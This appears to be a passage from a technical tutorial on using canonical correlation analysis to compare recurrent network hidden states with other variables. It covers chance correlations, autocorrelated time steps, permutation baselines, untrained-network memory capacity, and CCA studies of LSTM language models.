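With 1,000 rows, a true correlation of 0.7 barely raises the sample correlation above the chance level. The variate that CCA finds in H is also inaccurate, correlating at only 0.77 with the true one on the same rows. Bykhovskaya and Gorin suggest inverting the formula to estimate the true correlation from the sample correlation. This works well with 10,000 rows. With 1,000, true correlations from 0.58 to 0.70 all produce sample correlations between 0.89 and 0.90, so a tiny error in the sample correlation greatly changes the estimate.

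As a rule of thumb, *Embodied World Models* treats correlations above 0.8 as a sign that the agent has encoded spatial properties. According to the table, unrelated data would also exceed 0.8 with 1,000 independent rows, but would not come close with 4,000.

### How many rows are enough?

Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, used simulations with known true variates to find how many rows are enough. They measured dataset size in rows per feature, counting the features on both sides. For a true correlation of 0.3, they needed about 50 rows per feature to detect the relation at least 90% of the time and keep the errors in the correlation, the weights and the variates below 10%. Stronger relations needed fewer rows. The maze example has 569 features, so 50 rows per feature is about 28,000 rows.

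Published studies relating brain scans to behaviour typically have about five rows per feature. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 such analyses from 31 publications and found that rows per feature alone predicted the reported canonical correlation with an R² of 0.83, although the studies measured many different things. The formula for $\rho_{\max}$ helps explain this, because it depends only on each matrix's ratio of columns to rows. If both matrices have the same width, chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.60 with five rows per feature, 0.44 with ten and 0.20 with fifty.

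The same pattern appears in real data. In a dataset of about 1,000 people, with 100 principal components on each side, CCA weights estimated from separate groups of people hardly agreed. In a dataset of 20,000 people, they agreed almost perfectly, and the correlation settled at about 0.5. The first correlation was statistically significant in both datasets, so a significant result does not guarantee that the weights are worth interpreting.

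### Why time steps are not independent rows

Unlike the people in those datasets, consecutive hidden states are not independent samples, because the network computes each state from the one before. If the state changes slowly, a thousand steps may contain little more information than a few dozen.

We can calculate the loss for a simple kind of series, a first-order autoregressive or AR(1) series, in which each value is a fixed fraction $\varphi$ of the previous value plus fresh noise. Values $k$ steps apart then have a correlation of $\varphi^k$. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be two such series, independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sample correlation is approximately the average of the products $x_t y_t$. Its expected value is zero, and its variance is

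$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s,t}\varphi^{|s-t|}\,\varphi^{|s-t|} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\Big(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\varphi^{2k}\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

With independent rows, the variance would be $1/n$. The $n$ steps are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2}$$

independent rows. For $\varphi = 0.95$, this is about $0.05n$, so 1,000 steps are worth 51 rows. The typical size of a chance correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.14.

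If the two series have different coefficients, their product replaces $\varphi^2$. When one series has no autocorrelation, the product is zero and the effective sample size is not reduced, however slowly the other series changes. An agent's position changes slowly, and its hidden state may too, so the two can easily correlate by chance. This is less likely when the hidden state is compared with inputs drawn at random at every step.

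Using $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the formula for $\rho_{\max}$ is only a heuristic, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ is calculated for one pair of series with a single coefficient, while a hidden state has many units that change at different speeds. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that their results allow only a slight relaxation of the assumption that rows are independent. Suppose we have 4,000 steps of the maze data, reduced to 25 components on each side. If the steps were independent, chance alone could produce a correlation as high as 0.16. If every component had a coefficient of 0.95, the steps would count as about 205 independent rows, and the heuristic would put the chance level at 0.65.

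Without the reduction, the heuristic would wrongly imply many correlations of exactly 1, because 205 is far below 569. With 4,000 distinct rows, no correlation has to equal 1, but the chance correlations would still be well above the 0.50 in the table.

Unrelated time series can also correlate highly because both follow trends. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) revisits the statistician Udny Yule's century-old question of why unrelated time series sometimes give "nonsense-correlations". One reason is that many series follow simple shapes, and simple shapes resemble each other. For example, $t$ and $t^2$ correlate at 0.97 over any interval that starts at zero. If a unit's activity drifts upwards during each episode while the agent gets steadily further from its start, the activity will correlate with that distance even if it would drift in the same way wherever the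 agent went. The paper proposes reporting each series' Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it, alongside the correlation. A high correlation between two complex series is stronger evidence of a relationship than the same correlation between two simple ones.

### A procedure for sequences

The following steps deal with both overfitting and dependent rows. They assume many separate sequences, such as texts or episodes. A single long recording can be split into contiguous blocks, which are then treated as the sequences.

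1. Set aside some whole sequences for testing.
2. Reduce the number of columns with PCA, add a ridge, or do both.
3. Choose the number of components and the size of the ridge by splitting the training sequences again.
4. Fit the weights on the training sequences, apply them to the test sequences, and report the correlation of each pair of variates there.
5. Break the pairing between H and E in a way that preserves the order of steps within each, then repeat steps 2 to 4. Doing this many times gives a null baseline.
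6. Test the components in order, starting with the strongest, and stop at the first one that fails.

The split in step 1 has to keep neighbouring time steps together. If we assigned time steps individually at random, time step 500 might be in the test set while 499 and 501 were in the training set. The test rows would then be near-copies of training rows, and overfitted weights would appear to work on new data. If the blocks come from one recording, discarding some time steps at each boundary helps for the same reason.

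Another option for step 2 is *sparse CCA*, which forces most of the weights to zero. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025) develops a fast version for data with many columns. Sparse weights suit problems where a few columns, such as a handful of genes, account for the relation. They are harder to justify for hidden states, since networks appear to spread their content over many units.

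Step 3 matters because choosing settings is also fitting. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* re-examines a study that first selected the brain-connectivity features most correlated with patients' symptoms and then applied CCA to data from the same patients. The standard significance test doesn't account for that selection, which probably makes its p-values too low. The re-analysis therefore repeated both the selection and the CCA for each of 1,999 shuffles of the symptom data.

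#### Reading held-out correlations

To compute a held-out canonical correlation, we fit the weights on the training rows and measure the correlation on the test rows. This correlation can be negative, and it can be higher for a later pair of variates than for an earlier one. If we repeat the split, we should calculate the correlation within each test set and then average, because variates from different fits can differ in sign or order.

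Held-out correlations are also biased, but downward, because the fitted weights only approximate the best ones. In Helmer and colleagues' simulations, held-out correlations fell below the true correlation by about as much as training correlations exceeded it. A wide gap between the training and held-out correlations suggests that more data would help, and the true value probably lies between them.

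Squaring a held-out correlation doesn't always give the held-out R² either. The regression from the training rows predicts $\hat v_i = \hat\rho_i u_i$, where $\hat\rho_i$ is the training correlation. If the held-out correlation is $r_i$ and both variates still have variance 1 on the test rows, then

$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} = 2\hat\rho_i r_i - \hat\rho_i^2$$

For $\hat\rho_i$ = 0.9 and $r_i$ = 0.5, the held-out R² is 0.09, although $r_i^2$ is 0.25. For $r_i$ = 0.4, it is −0.09, which is worse than guessing the mean. This happens because the overfitted regression makes predictions that are too extreme. A claim that a variable is linearly decodable should therefore rest on the held-out R² of the actual predictions.

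#### A worked case with film data

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used most of these safeguards in *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, which compares different descriptions of the same animated films. One description came from the first layer of an image-recognition network, another consisted of embeddings of sentences that a language model wrote about each scene, and others were ratings, such as how pleasant the scene was. They used CCA only to compare these descriptions with one another, and used a separate regression model to predict viewers' brain activity.

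The films were short. *The Present* provided 240 rows, one every 0.8 seconds. The brain model used visual features reduced to 128 dimensions and scene descriptions reduced to 64. Even after this reduction, ordinary CCA on two thirds of the rows would produce roughly 30 correlations of exactly 1, whatever the film showed.

They avoided this by using ridge-regularised CCA and keeping only the first pair of variates. They cut two of the films into windows of 15 rows (12 seconds). For the third, *Partly Cloudy*, which had only one row every 2 seconds, they used windows of 8 rows (16 seconds). For cross-validation, they divided each film's windows into three groups, which kept rows from the same window together. They chose the ridge constant from 11 candidates, including zero, using a second three-way split within the training groups. The score was the correlation between the first pair of variates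 on the held-out group, averaged over the three groups.

With this method, the visual features and the scene descriptions were highly correlated in *Despicable Me* but almost uncorrelated in *Partly Cloudy*. Huang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions of *Partly Cloudy* capture more than low-level visual structure. That may be right, but held-out correlations tend to be too low when data is scarce, and *Partly Cloudy* provided only 168 rows, compared with 740 for *Despicable Me*. Part of the difference could therefore come from the amount of data.

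A scene can last longer than a window, so a test window may show the same scene as the training windows next to it. Longer windows would reduce this overlap but leave fewer windows to divide between training and testing. In the brain model, the researchers tried several window lengths, and one difference between age groups was significant with windows of 20 rows but not with 16. Trying more than one length is a sensible check for CCA too.

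#### Building a null baseline

Shuffling individual rows of E destroys its relation with H, but also its dependence over time. The shuffled E behaves like a series with no memory, for which chance correlations are low. An accidental match between two slow series can therefore look significant against this baseline.

Shuffling whole sequences avoids the problem. We cut the episodes to a common length, then pair the hidden states from one episode with the embeddings from another, step by step. Both matrices keep their internal order, so the baseline includes any trend that all episodes share. A correlation above this baseline reflects something specific to the episode. The baseline is too strict for testing whether the hidden state tracks the time since the start, because it already includes that relation.

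With a single long recording, we can build a baseline by shifting E in time relative to H and moving the steps that run off the end back to the beginning. The shift has to be longer than the time over which either series is correlated with its own past, and it should not be a multiple of the length of any regular cycle. If an agent repeats a 20-step loop, for example, a shift of 20, 40 or 60 steps would line the two series up again, and the baseline would contain the relation it should remove.

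Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn such baselines into a general correction for similarity scores, the one mentioned in the previous section that removed most of the upward trends in CKA and SVCCA. They prove that the cross-covariances between two independent representations with uncorrelated, unit-variance features have an expected sum of squares of $pq/(n-1)$, the same value as the chance sum of squared canonical correlations. This value grows with $p$ and $q$, so wider models can look more alike because of their width alone.

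Their method calculates the score for many shuffled pairings and uses a high quantile of the results, such as the 95th percentile, as a threshold. It sets scores below the threshold to 0 and rescales higher scores so that a perfect score stays at 1. If $m$ of $K$ shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is $(1+m)/(K+1)$, so 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01.

Gröger and colleagues also correct for reporting the best of many comparisons. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues' correction is to repeat the same search on every shuffle and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. A researcher who tries 20 time lags between H and E and reports the best one should apply the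 same correction.

Their shuffles permute individual rows, which assumes that every pairing is equally likely if the representations are unrelated. That is reasonable for separate images, but for the steps of a recurrent network, the method needs to shuffle whole sequences or shift them in time.

#### How many components are real?

Bartlett's test is the classical way to decide how many canonical correlations differ from zero. Suppose we have already accepted the first $m$ pairs. As *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* explains, the test combines all the remaining correlations into one statistic, which in its standard form is

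$$\chi^2 = -\Big(n-\frac{p+q+3}{2}\Big)\sum_{i>m}\log(1-\rho_i^2)$$

If the remaining true correlations are zero, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(p-m)(q-m)$ degrees of freedom. We start with $m=0$, increase $m$ by one each time the statistic is significant, and stop when it is not. The same sum appears in the Gaussian formula for mutual information, with a different factor in front.

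The test assumes independent rows and Gaussian data, and it is sensitive to outliers. Suppose two units and two embedding entries have sample canonical correlations of 0.2 and 0.05 over 1,000 steps. The statistic is 43, far above the 5% threshold of 9.5 for four degrees of freedom. If all the series have an AR(1) coefficient of 0.95, the 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 51 independent rows, and the statistic drops to 2.1, which is not significant.

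Permutation tests don't require Gaussian data, but the simplest version is also unreliable. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) shows that comparing each correlation with the one of the same rank in each shuffle produces too many false discoveries. Suppose only the first pair is real. The second correlation in the real data is then the largest one due to chance, but it is compared with the second-largest chance correlation in each shuffle, which is smaller. To avoid this bias, we can remove the variates we have already accepted from both sides, shuffle what remains, and compare the largest correlations.

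Winkler and colleagues also found inflated error rates when researchers first use regression to remove nuisance variables, such as age in a study of people or the step number in an episode. The regression makes the rows of residuals depend on one another, so they are no longer interchangeable even if the original rows were. When the nuisance variable is the step number, shuffling whole sequences avoids this problem, because each step keeps its position and the step number doesn't need to be removed. Passing such a test shows that H and E are related, but a network with random weights may pass it too.

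## How much does an untrained recurrent network already encode?

A recurrent network computes its hidden state from its inputs, so the two are related before any training. Take three units. The first copies the current input $x_t$, the second copies what the first held one step earlier, and the third copies what the second held one step earlier. The hidden state is then

$$h_t = (x_t,\; x_{t-1},\; x_{t-2})$$

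and its canonical correlations with the last three inputs are 1, 1 and 1. This arrangement is a delay line, and it owes its memory entirely to its wiring.

Most networks mix their inputs instead of storing them separately. The simplest case is a single unit that keeps 80% of its previous value and adds the new input:

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t = x_t + 0.8\,x_{t-1} + 0.64\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

Suppose the inputs are independent, with variance 1. The unit's variance is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … = 1/0.36, and its covariance with the input $k$ steps back is $0.8^k$. Its squared correlation with that input is $0.36 \times 0.64^k$, which gives 0.36, 0.23 and 0.15 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2 steps back. The squared correlations with all the inputs sum to 0.36/(1 − 0.64) = 1.

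With a factor of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the squared correlation with the current input falls to 0.10, but the squared correlation with the input ten steps back rises from 0.004 to 0.035. The squared correlations over all delays still sum to 1. If we keep the original unit, with its factor of 0.8, and add a second one with a factor of 0.5, driven by the same input, the R² for predicting the current input from both units is 0.84, and the R² values over all delays sum to 2.

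### Memory capacity

Herbert Jaeger proposed this sum as a measure of memory in a 2001 report on echo state networks, where the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only a linear readout. His *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* defines memory capacity as the sum, over all delays, of the squared correlation between the delayed input and the output of a linear readout trained to reproduce it. Jaeger starts the sum at a delay of one step, which gives the single unit a capacity of 0.64. *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2023) also includes the current input, which gives 1.

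With the current input included, memory capacity is a sum of squared canonical correlations. Let row $t$ of E contain the last $L$ inputs, $x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-L+1}$. If the inputs are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, then $\Sigma_{EE} = \sigma^2 I$. Adding up the R² for each column of E gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} R_k^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{EE}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{EH}\,\Sigma_{HH}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{HE}\right) = \sum_i \rho_i^2$$

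The matrix inside the trace is the one in Hotelling's eigenvalue equation, and its eigenvalues are the squared canonical correlations. At most $p$ of them are above zero and none exceeds 1, so the memory capacity can't exceed the number of units, however large $L$ is.

The same limit applies when each input is a vector. If the inputs are independent vectors with 300 uncorrelated entries each, a 512-unit state can linearly encode at most 512/300, or about 1.7, vectors' worth of input. It might encode one vector completely and part of another, or small parts of many.

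The sum of R² over delays no longer equals $\sum_i\rho_i^2$ if the inputs depend on one another. Suppose the input is an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.95, and one unit copies the current input. The unit has no memory, but it predicts the input $k$ steps back with an R² of $0.95^{2k}$, and these values sum to 10.3. The canonical correlations are not inflated in this way, because CCA whitens the stacked inputs. The unit's only canonical correlation is 1.

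#### Random linear networks reach the limit

If every unit is linear, the state is a weighted sum of past inputs. Each canonical correlation then approaches 1 as the stack of inputs grows, so the memory capacity equals the number of linearly independent units. Ballarin and colleagues prove this for inputs that are uncorrelated over time, if the influence of old inputs fades. They also cite a result that all the units are linearly independent with probability 1 when the weights are drawn at random from continuous distributions. A random linear network with 100 units therefore has 100 canonical correlations of 1 with its past inputs.

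Many published measurements fall short of this. Jaeger measured a capacity of about 120 in a random linear network with 400 units and attributed the shortfall to rounding errors, which accumulate over long delays. Ballarin and colleagues argue that a series of papers mistook such errors for properties of the architecture and recommended sparse or specially arranged connections to increase a capacity that was already at its maximum.

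Estimates of capacity can also be too high. According to Ballarin and colleagues' formula, with $p$ units and $n$ steps of data, the estimated R² at a long delay $k$ is too high by about $p/(n-k)$, which is also the chance level in CCA. For 100 units, 1,000 steps and 500 delays, these errors add about 70 to a true capacity of 100.

#### A random network with 20 units

Jaeger also tested a nonlinear network of 20 tanh units, with random connections between 15% of the pairs and input weights of +0.1 or −0.1. The input was random noise between −0.5 and 0.5. He left the network untrained and trained four linear readouts on 200 steps to reproduce the input from 4, 8, 16 and 20 steps earlier.

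Dividing the test errors he reports by the input's variance gives an R² above 0.999 for a delay of 4, 0.99 for 8 and 0.52 for 16. For a delay of 20, the readout did worse than guessing the mean, but R² rose to 0.92 when he reduced the input weights to ±0.001. Smaller inputs keep each unit near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line, so the network behaves almost linearly.

### Nonlinear functions of the past

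A nonlinear network may recall fewer of its inputs because it has combined them. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One unit copies the current input. A second unit is on only if the current input and the first unit's previous value are both +1, so it detects two +1s in a row. The R² values for predicting three functions of the past from this state are:

| Target | R² from the two units |
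|---|---|
| $x_t$ | 1 |
| $x_{t-1}$ | 0.5 |
| $x_t\,x_{t-1}$ | 0.5 |

The memory capacity is 1.5, which is 0.5 below the limit. The remaining 0.5 is capacity for the product of the last two inputs, which equals +1 when they match.

Information processing capacity extends memory capacity to include nonlinear functions of past inputs. We fill E with mutually uncorrelated functions, such as the inputs themselves, products of two inputs, and products of three. The same trace formula applies, so the R² values again sum to $\sum_i\rho_i^2$, which can't exceed the number of units.

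The sum reaches that limit under three fairly mild conditions: the functions in E can approximate any function of the past inputs, the influence of old inputs and of the starting state fades, and the units are linearly independent. Every unit is then a weighted sum of the functions in E, so every canonical correlation is 1.

Random weights already bring the total to its maximum, so training can only change which functions of past inputs make it up. Because the untrained network's state already encodes its past inputs, we can learn about the effect of training only by asking which particular functions of those inputs the state encodes.

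#### The effect of input scale

The balance between linear and nonlinear functions depends heavily on the scale of the inputs. In *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) prove that a random nonlinear network can have the highest or the lowest possible memory capacity depending only on input scale. They prove this for inputs that are $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability and an activation function that is exactly linear near zero and exactly constant far from it.

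If $\sigma$ is small enough, every unit stays in the linear range and the capacity equals the number of units. If $\sigma$ is large enough, the current input pushes every unit to +1 or −1, whatever the previous state was. The state then has only two possible values, one for each sign of the current input, and the units are identical apart from their signs, so the capacity is 1. The information processing capacity also falls to 1, because only one unit is linearly independent.

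In simulations of random networks with 30 units, some had a memory capacity close to 30 for small inputs, but the capacity of all of them dropped to 1 as the inputs grew. Ballarin and colleagues conclude that memory capacity has no practical value for ranking architectures. Their result also affects comparisons with untrained networks, because if training enlarges the input weights, that alone can reduce linear memory. The untrained network may then have a higher memory capacity than the trained one.

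### When memory looks like learning

If a recurrent network receives each word's embedding as input, even random weights carry some of that embedding, and some of the previous word's, into the hidden state. Hidden states can therefore correlate highly with word embeddings without any linguistic knowledge, and the correlation would be just as high if the text were in a language with no grammar.

Memory of past inputs can also be mistaken for a more abstract representation. Suppose something moves one step left or right at random, and a unit with a decay factor of 0.8 receives each move as input. The unit's R² is only 0.36 for the latest move but 0.72 for the net displacement over the last ten moves. Displacement is a sum of past inputs, and any unit that decays slowly computes something similar, so finding this result in a trained network would not show that the network had learned to track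 position.

Two networks with no connection between them will correlate if they receive the same input. For two single units with factors $a$ and $b$, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}{1-ab}$$

With factors of 0.8 and 0.5, this is 0.87. The same problem arises when comparing two trained language models on the same text, because both receive the same words as input.

### Removing the inputs with partial CCA

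Partial CCA tries to measure what two matrices share beyond a third. Let Z contain the current input and the last few before it. We use linear regression to predict H and E from Z, subtract the predictions, and apply CCA to the residuals. This is equivalent to replacing each covariance in the usual formulas with a partial covariance, such as

$$\Sigma_{HE\cdot Z} = \Sigma_{HE} - \Sigma_{HZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{ZE}$$

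The method can remove too little. If we regress the last $L$ inputs out of the two units with factors of 0.8 and 0.5, what remains is $0.8^L$ times the first unit's value $L$ steps ago and $0.5^L$ times the second's. Those earlier values correlate at 0.87, as the units did before the regression, so the partial correlation is still 0.87 however many recent inputs we remove. For $L = 10$, the residuals make up about 1% of the first unit's variance and a millionth of the second's. CCA ignores variance, so the correlation doesn't reflect how little is left. Reports of a partial correlation should therefore include the share of variance that remains after the regression.

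The regression also leaves nonlinear effects of the input in the residuals. If both networks represent the product $x_t\,x_{t-1}$, their residuals will correlate even if both have random weights.

In other cases, partial CCA removes exactly what the network learned. Suppose we train a network to output the sum of its last two inputs, and it develops a unit that equals this sum. Regressing out those inputs reduces the unit to zero. Similarly, if word embeddings linearly encode whether a noun is plural, regressing out the current word's embedding removes that property from the state, including any part that training amplified because the next word depended on it. A noise-free network's state depends only on its inputs and its starting state. Once the starting state's influence has faded, H depends only on the inputs, so partial CCA can only remove some functions of the inputs and keep others.

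The regression can also overfit, because five words with 300-entry embeddings give Z 1,500 columns. Its weights should be estimated from the training sequences only and then applied unchanged to the test sequences. Even then, the residuals are no longer interchangeable, which Winkler and colleagues identified as a problem for permutation tests.

### Controls that separate training from memory

If we compare the trained network with an untrained one, we don't have to decide which inputs to remove. To get the untrained baseline, we run the same architecture with random weights on the same inputs, then compute the canonical spectrum with the same dimension reduction, ridge penalty and held-out sequences. Repeating this with several sets of random weights shows how much the baseline varies. Shuffling the pairing of H and E tests something different, because it removes the correlation due to memory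 of the input along with all other correlation between them.

#### Random weights with matched scale

Different ways of choosing random weights can give very different baselines. Jaeger compared several untrained linear networks with 400 units. Making the recurrent weight matrix nearly a pure rotation raised the measured capacity from about 120 to almost 400. When he then scaled that matrix so that inputs faded extremely slowly, the capacity stayed close to 400, but the R² for even the most recent input dropped to about 0.5, while traces of inputs from more than 400 steps back remained.

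The random network should therefore match the trained one in the size of its weights and, if possible, in how fast old inputs fade. One option is to shuffle the trained weights within each matrix, which preserves their sizes and destroys their arrangement but can change how long inputs persist. It also helps to check that units in both networks have similar typical activity and saturate about equally often. A second baseline, using the network's actual initial weights, shows what training changed, whether through the scale of the weights or their arrangement.

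#### Shuffled targets

To test whether a state reflects the content of word embeddings or only which word occurred, we can shuffle the embedding table. Each word gets another word's vector and keeps it wherever it appears, whereas shuffling rows can give the same word different targets in different places.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 equally common words, and each enters the network as an unrelated random vector. If the state of an untrained 100-unit network depends linearly on the current word's vector alone, it recovers on average 100/999, or about 10%, of the variance of any embedding table, real or shuffled. If a trained network recovers 40% on the real table and 10% on shuffled ones, it must represent related words with related states.

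This control fails if the network receives the real embeddings as its input. Even with random weights, its state then contains a linear mixture of those embeddings, so CCA also gives a higher score for the real table.

#### Variables that the inputs do not linearly supply

We can also choose a target that no weighted sum of the inputs can predict. To check a candidate, we regress it on a long stack of past inputs and calculate the held-out R². If R² is close to zero, linear memory can't explain a successful readout from the hidden state. A random nonlinear network might still encode such a target, as the two-unit example did for the product $x_t\,x_{t-1}$, so we still need the untrained baseline.

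A network in which the influence of old inputs fades cannot encode some targets, such as whether the number of +1 inputs since the start of a long sequence is odd. Changing any single input changes the answer. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, a state that depends only on the last 50 inputs therefore contains no information about the answer after step 50. Most untrained networks with moderate weights lose old inputs in this way, so decoding this variable from a network's state late in a long sequence would be strong evidence that training had changed what the state holds.

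### Trained and untrained networks compared with a model of motor cortex

Salatiello and Giese (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Performance and Intrinsic Population Dynamics*, used an untrained baseline to test whether learning the same task gives networks the same internal activity. Their target was a simulated motor cortex, a 500-neuron network that produces muscle signals for reaching in different directions. They trained recurrent networks with 100, 200 or 500 units to produce the same signals. Some networks learned only the signals, while others also learned to reproduce the activity of a sample of the simulated neurons, ranging from 1% to 100%.

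Salatiello and Giese compared each network's activity with that of the simulated cortex using SVCCA, restricted to five pairs of variates. They did the same for an untrained network with 100 units and random connections. If $m$ is the mean correlation for a trained network and $m_0$ is the mean for the untrained one, their similarity index is

$$\frac{m - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

This score is 0 for a network that does no better than the untrained one and 1 for a perfect match. The networks that learned only the muscle signals reproduced them fairly well but scored close to 0, because their internal activity was no more similar to the simulated cortex than an untrained network's. Adding the activity of five neurons, 1% of the total, raised the similarity significantly, and adding more brought no significant further gain.

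The baseline used only one network size, and Salatiello and Giese do not say whether it received the same input signals as the trained networks. If it did not, it lacked a source of correlation that the trained networks had, which would make it more striking that they did not score higher than the baseline. The index also becomes unstable when the baseline is high. With $m_0 = 0.95$, a change of 0.01 in $m$ moves the index by 0.2.

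Learning a task sometimes makes a network's activity more similar to neural recordings. In the reaching study by Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues, the network trained to favour simple dynamics matched one monkey's neurons better than the untrained network did. It would score between 0.37 and 0.49 on Salatiello and Giese's index. This network also learned only to produce muscle activity, but favouring simple dynamics may have ruled out many solutions that look nothing like motor cortex.

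## What has the method found in recurrent language models?

The main studies that apply CCA to language in recurrent networks date from 2018 to 2021. They cover early speech models and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which carry a second vector, the cell state, alongside the hidden state. Researchers have since studied newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, mostly with other measures.

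### Which layers settle first?

Morcos and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next word on two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and the larger WikiText-2. They used PWCCA, the weighted mean, to compare each layer during training with its final form. On both collections, the layers nearest the input approached their final form first. A deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2 gave a similar result.

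The pattern in the deeper network changed noticeably with the unweighted mean. Morcos and colleagues take this as support for the weighting, but it also limits the finding to the directions that account for most of a layer's activity. Lower layers converge first in those directions, but the order may differ in directions that account for less activity.

Part of the similarity also comes from the input. A half-trained layer and its final version receive the same words, and even an untrained recurrent network retains recent inputs. This effect is probably largest in the first layer, which receives the words most directly, so that layer could look partly settled from the start. A fairer comparison would measure how far each layer's similarity rises above its value before training.

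In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) found the opposite order in a two-layer LSTM, where the first layer settled slightly after the second. They suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. They trained on 227 million tokens and examined the network only after each full pass through the text. Much of the early learning was probably over by the end of the first pass. The choice of score could also matter, because SVCCA weights all the directions it keeps equally, and Morcos and colleagues had found that the order depends on the weighting. Applying both scores to the same networks would help settle the question.

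### Do states a few words apart match?

Morcos and colleagues also grouped an LSTM's states by position (0 to 19) in blocks of 20 tokens and compared every group with group 19. Matching rows of groups 14 and 19, for example, are states five tokens apart. Even with CCA, similarity was low until late in the block, when only a few tokens separated the states. Too little data can't explain the low similarity, because small samples push correlations up. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the hidden state varies nonlinearly over the sequence.

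However, a completely linear network can give the same result. Take the single linear unit from the previous section, $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, with independent inputs. After $k$ more steps, its state is

$$h_{t+k} = a^k h_t + \big(x_{t+k} + a\,x_{t+k-1} + \dots + a^{k-1}x_{t+1}\big)$$

The part in brackets consists of inputs that arrived after step $t$. They are independent of $h_t$, so no function of $h_t$ can predict them, whether linear or not. The correlation between the two states is $a^k$. For $a = 0.8$:

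| Steps apart | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 19 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

If a linear network rotates its state, shrinks it by a factor $a$ and adds uncorrelated inputs of equal variance at each step, all its canonical correlations over $k$ steps equal $a^k$. In real text, neighbouring words depend on one another, so the correlations would differ, but each word still adds something that the earlier state did not contain. Low similarity across 20 tokens therefore doesn't show that the state changes nonlinearly.

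A better test would predict the states in group 19 from both the states in group 14 and the embeddings of the five tokens read in between. This gives an R² of 1 for the linear unit. With enough data, an R² well below 1 in an LSTM would indicate nonlinearity.

Simulations by Morcos and colleagues also suggest that new input contributes to the language models' low similarity between steps. The researchers ran small recurrent networks 1,000 times from random starting states, with no input. When a network only rotated its state, the states at all steps were equivalent under CCA, but not under cosine or Euclidean distance. The states were still similar under CCA when the update included a nonlinear term with a scale factor of up to 100. The language models, which received a new token at every step, had low similarity.

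In another experiment, the LSTM received the same input 20 times in a row. The CCA similarity between its states was high if the repetition began early in the text, but much lower if it began after many different tokens. This is better evidence of nonlinearity because, as long as every row repeats the same token, each later state is a fixed function of the earlier one, so new information can't explain a low correlation.

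Morcos and colleagues infer that the nonlinearity depends on what the network has already read. One possible reason is that the states lie close together after only a few tokens, and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a small region. After many different tokens, the states may be more spread out, so the function's curvature matters.

### Comparing a language model with taggers

Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA to study when a language model starts to represent grammar, meaning and topic. They trained their language model on Wikipedia and separately trained one-layer LSTMs to predict a tag for the next word. The semantic tags make distinctions that parts of speech do not, such as whether a comma stands for "and" or "or". The topic tag is the Wikipedia article the word comes from.

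| Tags | Number of classes | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after training on shuffled tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | 50 | 21 |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | 51 | 14 |
| Semantic class, coarse | 14 | 55 | 22 |
| Semantic class, fine | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| Topic | 100 | 36 | 5 |

After each pass through the training data, they compared the language model's embedding and recurrent layers with the corresponding layers of the fully trained taggers. The comparison used 191,000 tokens from 100 articles.

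Saphra and Lopez set an upper reference point by comparing two language models that differed only in their random starting weights. The similarity was only about 0.64, and they did not expect any tagger to exceed that. They used the taggers trained on shuffled tags as a lower reference point. These also scored above zero, which is unsurprising because the taggers and the language model read the same text.

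In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger, less similar to the semantic taggers and least similar to the topic tagger. In the first recurrent layer, its similarity to every tagger fell early in training and then rose. The embedding layers, which give a word the same vector in every context, were all highly similar to one another at first, but the language model's embeddings became less like the taggers' as training continued. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the embeddings first pick up simple properties of words that help with any language task, then replace some of them with properties that help predict the next word.

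The ranking of the taggers is harder to interpret. SVCCA averages over all the directions it keeps, but 17 tags can account for at most 16 independent directions, because the 17 yes/no columns always add up to 1. Most of the score may therefore come from content that has little to do with the tags. Applying CCA to the language model's states and the yes/no columns would directly measure how well the states encode the tags.

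The language model was less similar to the real topic tagger than to the one trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the language model discards the wider context it would need to identify the topic. The real topic tagger may instead discard details of individual words that the language model needs and the shuffled tagger keeps. The similarity score would then be low because the tagger lacks those details, even if the language model did encode the topic.

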